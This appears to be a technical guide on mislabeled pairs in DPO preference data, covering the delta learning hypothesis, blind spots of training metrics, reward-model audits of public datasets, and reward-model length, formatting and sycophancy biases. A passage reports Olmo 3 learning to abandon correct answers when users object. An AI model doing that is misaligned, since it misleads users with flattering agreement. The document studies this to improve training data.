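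The amount of noise in real datasets is uncertain. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of pairs may be corrupted or inconsistent. It also cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues for the claim that ten more percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by tens of points, but this holds only when more than 40% of the data is already wrong. Pan, Yang and colleagues used an automatic tool to look for label errors in five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4% and 47.8% of the samples, and some of those flags are surely mistaken.

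Random swaps are scattered by design, so most of this evidence concerns the milder case. Loss functions built to withstand random flips, such as the one proposed in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), also address that case. Gao and colleagues compared three types of noise and found similar harm at equal rates. This suggests that only the rate matters, but they measured harm by overall performance, which a reversal confined to a tenth of the prompts would barely change.

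### The delta learning hypothesis

Labels based on model size are bound to be wrong for some pairs. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training can still succeed. They hypothesize that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses, the delta, even when neither response is better than what the model already writes.

The first test of this used bold section headings, which a script can count. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote 5.9 of them per response before training. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. With the order reversed, it wrote 1.1. When both responses had three headings, it wrote 6.1. Training the model simply to imitate the three-heading responses lowered the count to 4.4. DPO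 evidently moves the model in the direction of the difference between the two responses, far beyond the examples themselves. This is useful when the labels are right, but it means that wrongly ordered pairs could push the model far in the wrong direction.

The second experiment used realistic pairs with some errors. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 50,000 prompts to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when they instead trained it with all the labels reversed. Both changes are small, but their directions agree with the hypothesis. Fine-tuning the model to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, so the gain did not come from the chosen responses alone.

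They then tried to replace the preference data of Tülu 3, an openly documented model. Its developers had collected responses from strong models and paid about \$10,000 for GPT-4o to rate them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, but took every chosen response from Qwen 2.5 3B and every rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and did not use a judge to rate them. The starting model averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. Training raised the average to 63.4 with the new pairs and 63.0 with the original data, even though GPT-4o rated the new chosen responses lower (3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original ones).

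They also had GPT-4o relabel the same pairs. Its labels matched the size-based ones in 80.5% of pairs, and training on them gave an average of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the size-based labels. GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the 19.5% disagreement isn't the error rate of the size-based labels. Still, more than a few of those labels were probably wrong, and the model learned well from them anyway.

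A theorem in the same paper shows how this can work in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Two "teachers" answer yes or no to each input, and a student learns to prefer the answer of the more accurate teacher. On average, the student moves in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert},$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the parameters of the better and the worse teacher. This difference points towards the truth because the better teacher is closer to it. For example, take a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time. With more than 2,000 input dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

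If the teachers' mistakes are independent, only the better teacher is right on $0.7\times0.4=28\%$ of inputs, and only the worse one is right on $0.3\times0.6=18\%$. The other inputs contribute nothing because both teachers give the same answer. So about 39% of the pairs with different answers are wrongly ordered, and the student still improves.

The proof holds only if the teachers' errors are nearly unrelated to the student's, which is almost always true of teachers drawn at random in many dimensions. But two language models from the same family are not random draws, and the assumption leaves out cases such as errors that cluster in one kind of prompt.

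### How bad the rejected response has to be

Training on correctly ordered pairs does not always improve a model. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average quality gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. The datasets that paired the 72B model with the 32B and the 14B model made the trained model worse than it was before training. Geng and colleagues suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of both responses, which does harm when both are much better than what the model would write itself.

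In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a reward model to sort five responses per prompt from best to worst, then varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. With the best response as the chosen one, raising the rejected response from worst to high quality lowered the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%. With the worst response as the rejected one, lowering the chosen response from best to low quality cut the win rate from 36.5% to 25.8%.

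Wrongly ordered pairs can still matter. In these experiments, the chosen response always came from a higher tier than the rejected one. A wrongly ordered pair uses the worse response as the chosen one, which lowers the quality of the response that matters most in Pan, Cai and colleagues' results.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking DPO* that the loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses. The model can therefore lower the loss by driving the probability of the rejected response $y_r$ towards zero, even if the chosen response $y_c$ becomes no more likely. In a wrongly ordered pair, $y_r$ is the better response, so this suppresses it, and its probability may go to a third response outside the pair.

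### Differences that run through the whole dataset

Size-based pairs make up only about half of Olmo 3's preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026), there are 125,000 of them, all with a preferred response from Qwen 3 32B and a rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B. GPT-4.1 labeled another 125,000 pairs, with responses from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 more are multi-turn conversations. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers combined the two main kinds because their gains complemented each other. So they did not treat size alone as a full substitute for a judge.

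In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, in which an LLM judge had ranked responses from many models. The model's average score over four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. They then regenerated the responses with one larger and one smaller model and labeled the larger model's response as preferred. Over several such model pairs, the average change was −0.14. This conflicts with the result of Geng and colleagues, whose pairs had matched the original data when used to train the 7B version of the same model (55.0 against 54.8). The two papers trained models of different sizes and mostly used different generators, which may explain part of the conflict. Together, the results suggest that training can succeed when the preferred responses are better only on average, but doesn't reliably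 do so.

Curci and colleagues trace the problem to style. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller one in a fraction $p_r$. A rule that looks only at bullet points then predicts the label with accuracy

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert .$$

If the two models use bullet points in 80% and 30% of their responses, the rule is right 75% of the time, and adding more pairs from the same models does not change that. Averaging over a dataset can also hide such shortcuts. If the fractions are 80% and 30% on math prompts but 30% and 80% on an equal number of other prompts, both models use bullet points in 55% of all responses. The rule is then right only 50% of the time overall, although it is right 75% of the time on math prompts and its opposite is right 75% of the time on the others.

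These pairs need not be wrongly ordered at all. The trouble is that DPO cannot separate quality from whatever else distinguishes the two sides. Pan, Cai and colleagues prove that when the chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

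It favors whatever the first source writes more often than the second, good or bad.

Blank and colleagues measured sycophantic agreement, meaning how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Qwen 3 32B does this 22.5 times as often as Qwen 3 0.6B. In the 7B version of Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. Training on the size-based pairs alone brought it to 35%, and swapping all their labels brought it down to 0.6%. The dataset contains no overt examples of the behavior. Only 11 conversations have a user correcting a fact, and in those both responses comply with a reasonable request. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious pairs barely helped. The signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset, so scoring one pair at a time is unlikely to reveal the effect.

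### Why the usual measurements miss the problem

During DPO, developers usually watch the loss, the average implicit margin and the share of pairs with a positive implicit margin, which training software often reports as "reward accuracy". All three measure how well the model agrees with the labels. When the model learns to favor the worse response in a wrongly ordered pair, the loss on that pair falls below 0.69, just as it does for a correctly ordered pair.

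These numbers can even look better for the worse model. Suppose two models are trained on the earlier dataset with 11.5% errors. The first ranks the better response higher in every pair. It agrees with 95% of the labels on disputed questions and 30% on settled ones, so its reward accuracy is $0.9\times95\%+0.1\times30\%=88.5\%$. The second does the same on disputed questions but ranks the worse response higher on settled ones. It therefore agrees with 70% of the settled labels, which raises its reward accuracy to 92.5%, and a developer choosing by accuracy would pick it over the first.

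Curci and colleagues found that data from a single pair of models gave substantially higher margins and accuracy during training than data from many models, but worse benchmark results, whichever model they trained. Stylistic shortcuts in the single-pair data made the labels easier to predict.

Holding out part of the data for testing doesn't help if the same recipe produced it. The held-out pairs contain the same share of wrong labels on the same kinds of prompt, so the second model would again score 92.5%. Test sets labeled by humans can also contain errors, as the test split of the widely used HH-RLHF dataset does. Experiments with swapped labels can expose the damage because the researchers leave the test labels alone, but a developer whose labels all come from one recipe has no separate set of labels to test against.

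External benchmarks don't depend on the labels, but their average scores are not very sensitive to wrong ones. When Geng and colleagues reversed every label in their Llama experiment, the average fell only 0.7 points below the untrained model. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model trained on reversed labels even scored higher (72.1) than the one trained on correct labels (71.4). If reversing the whole dataset does so little, the effect of reversing a tenth of it could easily be smaller than the variation between training runs.

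An average can also hide large changes that offset each other. In the comparison of size-based and GPT-4o labels, the size-based labels gave an average half a point higher. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, they gave 57.7, while GPT-4o's labels gave 62.4.

Benchmarks also miss some effects. To test for sycophantic agreement, Blank and colleagues chose 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. If only those first answers were scored, Olmo 3 would get a perfect score both before and after DPO, even though the share of correct answers it abandoned under pressure more than doubled after DPO.

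## Scoring the pairs and reading the agreement rate

The metrics that developers watch during DPO all assume the labels are correct. Scores from an off-the-shelf reward model don't depend on the labels, and a developer can compute them before training starts. For each pair, the developer scores both responses and subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score to get the reward margin. The agreement rate is the share of pairs with a positive margin, and a pair is flagged if its rejected response scores higher. The code is short, but choosing the reward model and interpreting the result take more care.

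### Choosing a standard and a reward model

It helps to first write down, in one sentence, what the rejected responses are supposed to get wrong. For the goldfish recipe this could be "breaks a formatting condition in the prompt", and for edited clinical answers "contains an error that the original lacks". The sentence determines which accuracy figures matter. Sometimes it also shows that a reward model is unnecessary. For example, a script can check for the letter g more reliably than a reward model can.

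*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) points out that most benchmarks for reward models measure general quality, such as correctness and helpfulness. A reward model can therefore rank near the top of a leaderboard even if no one has tested it on candor or brevity.

The next step is to find a reward model that is accurate on similar prompts. The original RewardBench no longer helps much with this. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same.

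Several newer benchmarks are available. RewardBench 2 also covers math and safety. RM-Bench uses injected errors and restyled answers to test whether a reward model scores substance above style, according to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026). *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, introduced PPE, which contains 16,038 human votes between answers from 20 leading models. It also contains answers that a program can mark right or wrong. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) also uses JudgeBench, which has 620 pairs of responses from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For narrower needs, *LegalRewardBench* (2026) lists IF-RewardBench for instruction following and RAG-RewardBench for answers based on retrieved documents.

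Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight models from Liu, Zeng and colleagues, is a reasonable default. The models range from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so even the largest runs on a single graphics card. They are still in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model, takes its rewards from the Qwen3-8B version. Newer reward models may do better on a given kind of prompt, so recent results are worth comparing. The scores below are for the Qwen3-8B version. Those for the parts of RewardBench 2 come from Malik and colleagues, and the rest come from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

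| What the test pairs measure | Benchmark | Score | Guessing | Accuracy per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, safety and reasoning | RewardBench | 93.7% | 50% | 93.7% |
| Substance over style | RM-Bench | 82.6% | 50% | 82.6% |
| Verifiably correct answers | PPE, correctness | 75.1% | 50% | 75.1% |
| Objective judgment on hard tasks | JudgeBench | 73.4% | 50% | 73.4% |
| Users' votes | PPE, preference | 70.6% | 50% | 70.6% |
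| Staying on topic | RewardBench 2, Focus | 96.4% | 25% | 96.4–98.8% |
| Factual accuracy | RewardBench 2 | 79.9% | 25% | 79.9–93.3% |
| Precise instructions | RewardBench 2 | 50.0% | 25% | 50.0–83.3% |

The last column gives ranges because RewardBench 2 tests whether a model picks the best of four responses, while a dataset check compares two. The reward model fails a prompt if the chosen response loses to at least one of the three rejected ones. If its score is $B$, its average accuracy on individual pairs is between $B$, when all three comparisons fail on every failed prompt, and $(2+B)/3$, when only one fails.

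So the same reward model could be almost perfect or barely better than chance, depending on what the pairs test. For a dataset used to train a model on users' general preferences, the relevant figure is 70.6%, not 93.7%.

*Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) notes that several papers question whether benchmark accuracy on narrow, static datasets predicts how well a reward model generalizes or how useful it is in training. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the paper that accompanies PPE, Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between top models' RewardBench scores and the quality of the language models trained with them. Usefulness in training matters less for checking a dataset, because the reward model only has to order existing pairs and no model is being trained that could exploit its weaknesses. Generalization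 still matters, since the pairs in the dataset may differ from those in any benchmark.

What the reward model trained on also matters. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million, which they gathered from more than 40 public sources. Anyone checking a public dataset should find out whether it was in that pool, though pairs that a developer has just generated can't have been in it.

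### Scoring both responses under the same prompt

Chat models use special markers for the beginning and end of each turn, and each model family has its own format, called a chat template. A reward model learned to score text in one template, usually from its internal state at the last token. If the script uses another family's template or leaves out the final marker, the reward model still returns a score, but it may be a poor measure of the response's quality. Many developers publish an example with expected scores, and reproducing them is a quick way to catch this mistake.

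Length limits can cause a similar problem. Suppose $y_r$ is a copy of $y_c$ with one wrong dosage near the end, and the software cuts every input at 2,048 tokens. If the wrong dosage comes after the cut, the reward model scores the same text twice and the margin is zero.

The reward model should score both responses with the prompt $x$ from the training data, without any text the developer added to produce the bad response. RLCD's negative prompt, for instance, describes the assistant's reply as harmful. A reward model given that prompt may score a harmful reply higher because it fits the description.

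Using a different prompt for each response also makes the subtraction meaningless, because the prompt-dependent part of the score, $f(x)$, no longer cancels. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score 2.1 and 0.9 under the plain prompt, and the negative prompt raises every score by 1.5. The rejected response gets 2.4 under the negative prompt, so the script flags a correctly ordered pair.

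In the goldfish pair, by contrast, the condition about the letter g is part of the training prompt, so it has to stay in for both poems. Without it, the second poem would just be a decent poem about a goldfish. The same rule applies to a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. It stays if the trained model will see it and is removed if only the generating model saw it.

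### Reading the margins

If the developer scored only a sample of the pairs, the agreement rate is an estimate. For a true rate of 75%, a random sample of 200 pairs gives a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and a sample of 5,000 gives about 1.2. A few thousand pairs are enough to estimate the overall rate. Scoring every pair is still worthwhile when the developer wants to find individual flagged pairs or compare small categories.

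A positive mean margin can hide a low agreement rate. Suppose 10% of the pairs have a margin of 20 because the rejected response is gibberish, and the other 90% have a margin of −0.5. The mean margin is then 1.55, although the agreement rate is only 10%.

A histogram of the margins shows the difference. In this example, it would have a tall bar just left of zero and a small one far to the right. More realistic histograms are harder to read, but a few shapes are informative. A narrow peak around zero suggests many pairs contain two very similar responses. A second hump on the negative side suggests the recipe fails systematically for some kind of prompt. A long positive tail often means some rejected responses are so bad that the model would learn little from them.

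The agreement rate and the histogram should also be split by task type, because the overall rate can look fine while one category is reversed, like the settled questions in the earlier "candid" assistant example. An LLM can sort the prompts into categories, and the recipe often already includes useful ones, such as the type of inserted error or the source of the prompt.

Someone then has to read a sample of the pairs. Reading twenty or thirty from each end of the histogram, and as many from around zero, is usually enough to understand its shape. The pairs with the most negative margins tend to include simple bugs, such as swapped columns or an empty chosen response, as well as pairs whose rejected response really is better. They also include more than their share of the reward model's own mistakes, because selecting the most extreme scores also selects for scoring errors. At the positive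 end, some rejected responses may break off mid-sentence or use the wrong language. It is best to sample within each category, because otherwise the extreme pairs may all come from the same one.

### An audit of five public datasets

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, applied this kind of check to five public DPO datasets. They scored the responses with FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label each prompt's task category, difficulty and quality.

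| Dataset | Size | Where the order comes from | Agreement with FsfairX | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Mixture of more than seven datasets | 70–80% | Widely spread |
| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | Mixture of public pairs with high-scoring chosen responses | 70–80% | Widely spread |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4's scores | 70–80% | Widely spread |
| HelpSteer | 10,681 prompts | Mean of human ratings | 70–80% | Close to zero |
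| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Bugs inserted into working code | Higher | Some large, some small |

Only the code dataset is labeled entirely by construction, and it had the highest agreement. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that syntax errors and missing features are easier to spot than differences in prose quality. That is plausible, but the chosen versions also contain explanatory comments, which the rejected versions may lack. A reward model could get many of these pairs right just by preferring commented code. In some pairs, the comments were the only difference, so the rejected program worked as well as the chosen one. The score margins for those pairs were small.

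HelpSteer's low margins have a different explanation. Its annotators rated each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Djuhera and colleagues formed pairs by comparing the mean ratings. A point for verbosity therefore counted as much as a point for correctness, so some of the flagged pairs may reflect this averaging rather than annotator mistakes. Djuhera and colleagues call the use of mean scores simplistic and add that many pairs contain nearly identical responses.

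The audit flagged a noticeable share of pairs in most task categories, so the disagreement did not come from one unusual kind of prompt. Chosen responses to well-written prompts also received higher average rewards, which Djuhera and colleagues take as evidence that poorly written prompts may lead to poorer preference data. However, raw scores are not comparable across prompts because the prompt itself can raise or lower them, so the trend could come from the prompts instead of the quality of the answers.

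FsfairX was also not entirely independent of the data, because its training data included UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO contains UltraFeedback samples too. If anything, this overlap should have raised the agreement rate, but the rate for UltraFeedback was only about 75%.

Djuhera and colleagues rescored TuluDPO and ORPO with an earlier Skywork reward model to test whether their results depended on the choice of reward model. The two models' histograms had similar shapes, but Skywork's had longer tails on both sides, with more strongly negative margins. The researchers prefer FsfairX for its stability, but Skywork's wider spread may only reflect a different scale. Similar histograms also do not show that the two models flagged the same pairs. If each flags 25% of a dataset, they may flag the same pairs or entirely different ones. If their flags were unrelated, both would flag only about 6% of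 the pairs.

### Why disagreement is not an error count

Djuhera and colleagues conclude that wrongly ordered pairs are common in these datasets. They found that training only on pairs where FsfairX's scores matched the labels gave better models, which suggests that the flags are informative. But an agreement rate of 75% does not mean that 25% of the labels are wrong, because some of the disagreement comes from the reward model's errors.

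Suppose a fraction $q$ of the labels is right, and the reward model orders a pair correctly with probability $a$. Suppose also that its mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. With only two possible orders, the reward model agrees with the label if both are right or both are wrong. The agreement rate $A$ is therefore

$$A = aq+(1-a)(1-q),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{A+a-1}{2a-1}.$$

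With $A=0.75$ and $a=0.85$, $q$ is $0.60/0.70\approx0.86$. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, the four possible outcomes are as follows.

| | Reward model agrees | Reward model disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label right | 72,857 | 12,857 | 85,714 |
| Label wrong | 2,143 | 12,143 | 14,286 |
| Total | 75,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |

Only 12,143 of the 25,000 flagged pairs, or about 49%, are wrongly ordered. In the rest, the label is right and the reward model is wrong. The reward model is right 85% of the time, but there are six times as many correctly ordered pairs as wrongly ordered ones, so even a low error rate flags many correct pairs. The check also misses 2,143 wrongly ordered pairs because the reward model agrees with the wrong label.

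The result is very sensitive to $a$. With $a=0.80$ and the same agreement rate, $q$ rises to $0.55/0.60\approx0.92$, and only about 27% of the flagged pairs are wrongly ordered.

| Reward model's accuracy $a$ | Right labels $q$ | Flagged pairs that are wrongly ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 27% |
| 0.85 | 86% | 49% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 68% |
| 0.95 | 78% | 84% |

An agreement rate of 75% can therefore come from a dataset with no wrong labels or from one where more than a fifth are wrong. Few developers know their reward model's accuracy on their own data to within five points. The Skywork model in the earlier table scored from 70.6% to 93.7% on pairwise benchmarks.

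With the lowest of these figures, $a=0.706$, the formula gives a $q$ of 111%, which is impossible. If the mistakes are independent and the reward model is better than chance, the agreement rate can't exceed $a$. Here it does, so one of the assumptions is wrong. The dataset may be easier than the benchmark, or the reward model and the labels may share some mistakes.

Something like this may have happened with UltraFeedback. Djuhera and colleagues mention that the reward model released with that dataset was 66% to 71% accurate. If FsfairX was no better, its 75% agreement would be too high for the mistakes to be independent. That would not be surprising, because FsfairX was trained on the same labels.

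### Close pairs and the independence assumption

Independence here means that the reward model is as likely to be right about a pair whose label is wrong as about one whose label is right. It fails if the reward model and the recipe favor the same superficial features, such as length. It also fails because some pairs are harder than others. When two responses are almost equally good, the recipe is more likely to put them in the wrong order, and the reward model is more likely to misjudge them.

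Suppose 80% of the pairs in a dataset are clear. For these, 95% of the labels are right and the reward model is right 90% of the time. The other 20% are close, and both figures drop to 60%. The agreement rate is then 86% for the clear pairs, 52% for the close ones and 79.2% overall. The reward model's average accuracy is 84%. With that average, the formula gives an estimate of 7% wrong labels, but the true figure is 12%. The estimate is too low because the labels and the reward model tend to be right on the same pairs, which raises the agreement rate.

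Applying the formula to each group separately would give the right answer if the developer knew $a$ for each group. This is difficult for close pairs. When $a=0.6$, the formula divides by $2a-1=0.2$, so an error of 2 points in the agreement rate shifts the estimate of $q$ by 10 points.

Benchmark accuracy is a poor substitute here because many benchmarks deliberately use pairs that differ clearly. PPE's human votes are closer to the hard case, since they compare answers from leading models. Frick and colleagues found that reward models from 2024 matched the votes on PPE's difficult prompts only 57% to 67% of the time. A baseline that judged answers by length alone reached 60%, higher than several of the reward models. Voters also disagree with one another, so even an ideal reward model would score well below 100%, but $a=0.85$ would still be far too high an estimate for such pairs.

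Exact ties distort the count further, because neither order is right. Suppose 20% of the pairs are ties, and the reward model agrees with half of those labels by chance. The other labels are all correct, and the reward model is 85% accurate on those pairs. The agreement rate is then $0.2\times50\%+0.8\times85\%=78\%$. That is within the range Djuhera and colleagues found for four of their five datasets, even though no pair in this example is wrongly ordered.

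## How the reward model's own biases distort the check

The agreement rate goes up whenever the recipe and the reward model favor the same surface feature, whether or not the labels are right. Length is the most familiar example. If a recipe tends to make chosen responses longer than rejected ones and the reward model tends to score longer responses higher, the two will agree on many pairs regardless of which response is better.

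Suppose a developer scores 1,000 pairs and splits them by length.

| | Pairs | Reward model agrees | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response is longer | 700 | 630 | 90% |
| Chosen response is shorter | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |

The reward model scores the preferred response higher in 75% of pairs overall, but in only 40% of pairs where the preferred response is shorter, which is worse than chance. It scores the longer response higher in 630 + 180 = 810 pairs, while the labels favor the longer response in only 700.

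The 40% could mean that the reward model is biased towards length. It could also mean that the labels really are worse when the chosen response is short, for instance because some chosen responses broke off early. The table fits both explanations. If the labels are equally reliable in both rows, a rough calculation shows how strong the bias would have to be. Let the reward margins be normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and mean $d+b$ when the chosen response is longer and $d-b$ when it is shorter. Here $d$ is the part of the margin that follows the label and $b$ is the part that follows length. Then

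$$\Phi(d+b)=0.9,\qquad \Phi(d-b)=0.4,$$

which gives $d\approx0.51$ and $b\approx0.77$. Length would affect the margin more than the label does, and without it the agreement rate would be about 70% in both rows.

The bias also affects which pairs the check flags. Of the 250 flagged pairs, 180 have a shorter chosen response, although such pairs make up only 30% of the data. If the developer deleted every flagged pair, the chosen response would be longer in 84% of the remaining pairs, up from 70%. Training on them would therefore push the model toward longer responses more strongly than training on the original dataset.

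### Length

FsfairX, the reward model used to audit the five public datasets, shows a milder version of this pattern. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split RewardBench pairs by length. FsfairX ordered 95.1% of them correctly when the preferred response was longer and 77.9% when it was shorter. A smaller reward model called GRM scored 89.9% and 89.3% on the same two groups, so the second group isn't simply harder.

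In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) varied the length of solutions while keeping their correctness fixed. For each grade-school math problem, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution of similar length (171 and 184 words on average). They then had a language model pad the correct one to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct solution equally often whether or not it is padded.

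None of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored solutions independently of length. One from 2023, based on the small language model DeBERTa, was no better than chance on solutions of normal length but usually picked the correct one once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for long answers, which seems to have overcorrected.

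Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, a model from one of those newer families, still favours long answers on chat prompts. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 pairs from a public collection of users' votes between chatbot answers. In each pair, the voter had picked the shorter response, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the voters on 20% to 51% of these pairs, with an average of 33%. The Skywork model agreed on 23%.

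These figures probably overstate the bias, because selecting pairs in which the shorter response won also selects for mistaken votes. Suppose that, before this selection, the longer response is better in 80% of pairs and voters are right 75% of the time. The shorter response then wins 35% of the votes, 15% correctly and 20% by mistake, so even a perfect reward model would agree with only 43% of those votes. Still, for a perfect reward model's agreement to fall to 23%, voters would have to be wrong much more often, or longer responses would have to be better in many more of the pairs.

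The two experiments used different sizes of Skywork model, so they don't prove that a single model's length bias reverses between math and chat. But they show that a developer can't assume a reward model's length bias is the same everywhere. The same recipe could produce an inflated agreement rate on chat prompts and too many flags on math problems.

### Formatting

RM-Bench tests how formatting affects a reward model's judgment by making the better response more or less elaborate in style than the worse one. Shinoda and colleagues found that FsfairX chose the better response 88.4% of the time when that response was more elaborate and 49.8% when it was plainer. A reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 92.8% and 52.4%, so size alone does not solve the problem.

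The effect depends heavily on the task. When the better response had plainer formatting, the five reward models that Liu, Miao and colleagues tested averaged 85% accuracy on safety prompts but only 26% on chat. This may be because the difference between a refusal and a harmful answer is obvious enough to outweigh the formatting, whereas two chat answers might differ only in a factual detail.

In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, two responses explain why leaves change color in autumn. One is long, uses bold text and invents an "autumn hormone", and the other is short and correct. FsfairX scored the false one at −3.031 and the correct one at −3.047. The scores differ by only 0.016, but the agreement rate counts only which response scored higher.

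Formatting features also tend to occur together, which makes it hard to attribute the effect to any one of them. FsfairX was right in 90.8% of RewardBench pairs where the preferred response had more exclamation marks and 71.1% of those where it had fewer. But responses that open with "Sure!" may be longer and use more lists, so the exclamation marks may contribute little to this gap.

### Agreement with the user and confident tone

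To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to the user's question. They used only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favored it in 24% (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) to 63% of cases. A 2025 model from the Allen Institute for AI favored correct suggestions 99.6% of the time and wrong ones 58% of the time.

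This bias matters most for datasets meant to teach a model to correct its users. If $y_c$ corrects a mistake in the prompt and $y_r$ goes along with it, the reward model may flag the pair even though the label is right. If a recipe instead produces chosen responses that give in to the user, the check can miss the problem because the reward model favors those responses. A reward model with this bias is therefore bad at detecting the kind of sycophancy that Olmo 3 learned during DPO.

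Hedging has a similar effect. Fein and colleagues compared answers that began "The answer is" with the same answers introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five reward models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The hedge was a stock phrase in front of a short answer, so the penalty may be smaller for a well-explained doubt in a longer response.

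A strong bias against hedging would make the check useless for the earlier dataset, which pairs a preferred "candid" assistant with a rejected "overconfident" one. Suppose every chosen response hedges and the reward model always scores the unhedged response higher. It would then flag every pair, and only 11.5% of the flags would be right, because 11.5% of the dataset's labels are wrong.

### The style of particular models

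A reward model may also favor text that resembles the output of particular language models, perhaps because similar text won many comparisons in its training data. Fein and colleagues tested for this with 4,800 responses from 24 language models. They measured how probable each response was under one language model, relative to the median of nine others, and correlated this measure with the reward score. A positive correlation means that the reward model gives higher scores to text that is more typical of that language model than of the others.

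The correlation averaged about 0.1 in absolute value for each of the five reward models, and for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. Suppose the same correlations held between the differences within pairs and both differences were normally distributed. Picking the response more typical of one language model would then match the reward model's choice in 53% of pairs at a correlation of 0.1 and 63% at 0.4, compared with 50% with no correlation. But Fein and colleagues computed the correlations across prompts, where scores are not strictly comparable, so the effect within pairs could be larger or smaller.

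The direct evidence that reward models favor the family of language models they were built on comes from Malik and colleagues, not from these results. According to Fein and colleagues' summary, their analysis found that reward models rank responses from their own family slightly higher on average. This preference would largely cancel out in a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses both come from Qwen models. If the chosen responses come from Qwen and the rejected ones from Llama, it would shift every margin in the same direction. In that case, a reward model built on a third family is safer.

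Malik and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning works much worse when the reward model and the model being trained come from different lineages. Like other results about how useful reward models are in training, this matters little for checking a dataset.

### What corrections achieve and cost

The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for length from each score. Shinoda and colleagues tested a penalty of 0.001 per character, which would turn a margin of 0.3 into −0.2 if the chosen response were 500 characters longer. For FsfairX, it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 77.9% to 85.1% when the preferred response was shorter and lowered it from 95.1% to 93.5% when it was longer. The right penalty depends on the spread of the reward model's scores, so 0.001 may be far too large or too small for another model. A more elaborate length correction based on local regression mostly reversed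 FsfairX's bias on RM-Bench, raising accuracy from 49.8% to 80.1% when the better response was plainly styled but cutting it from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better response was elaborately styled.

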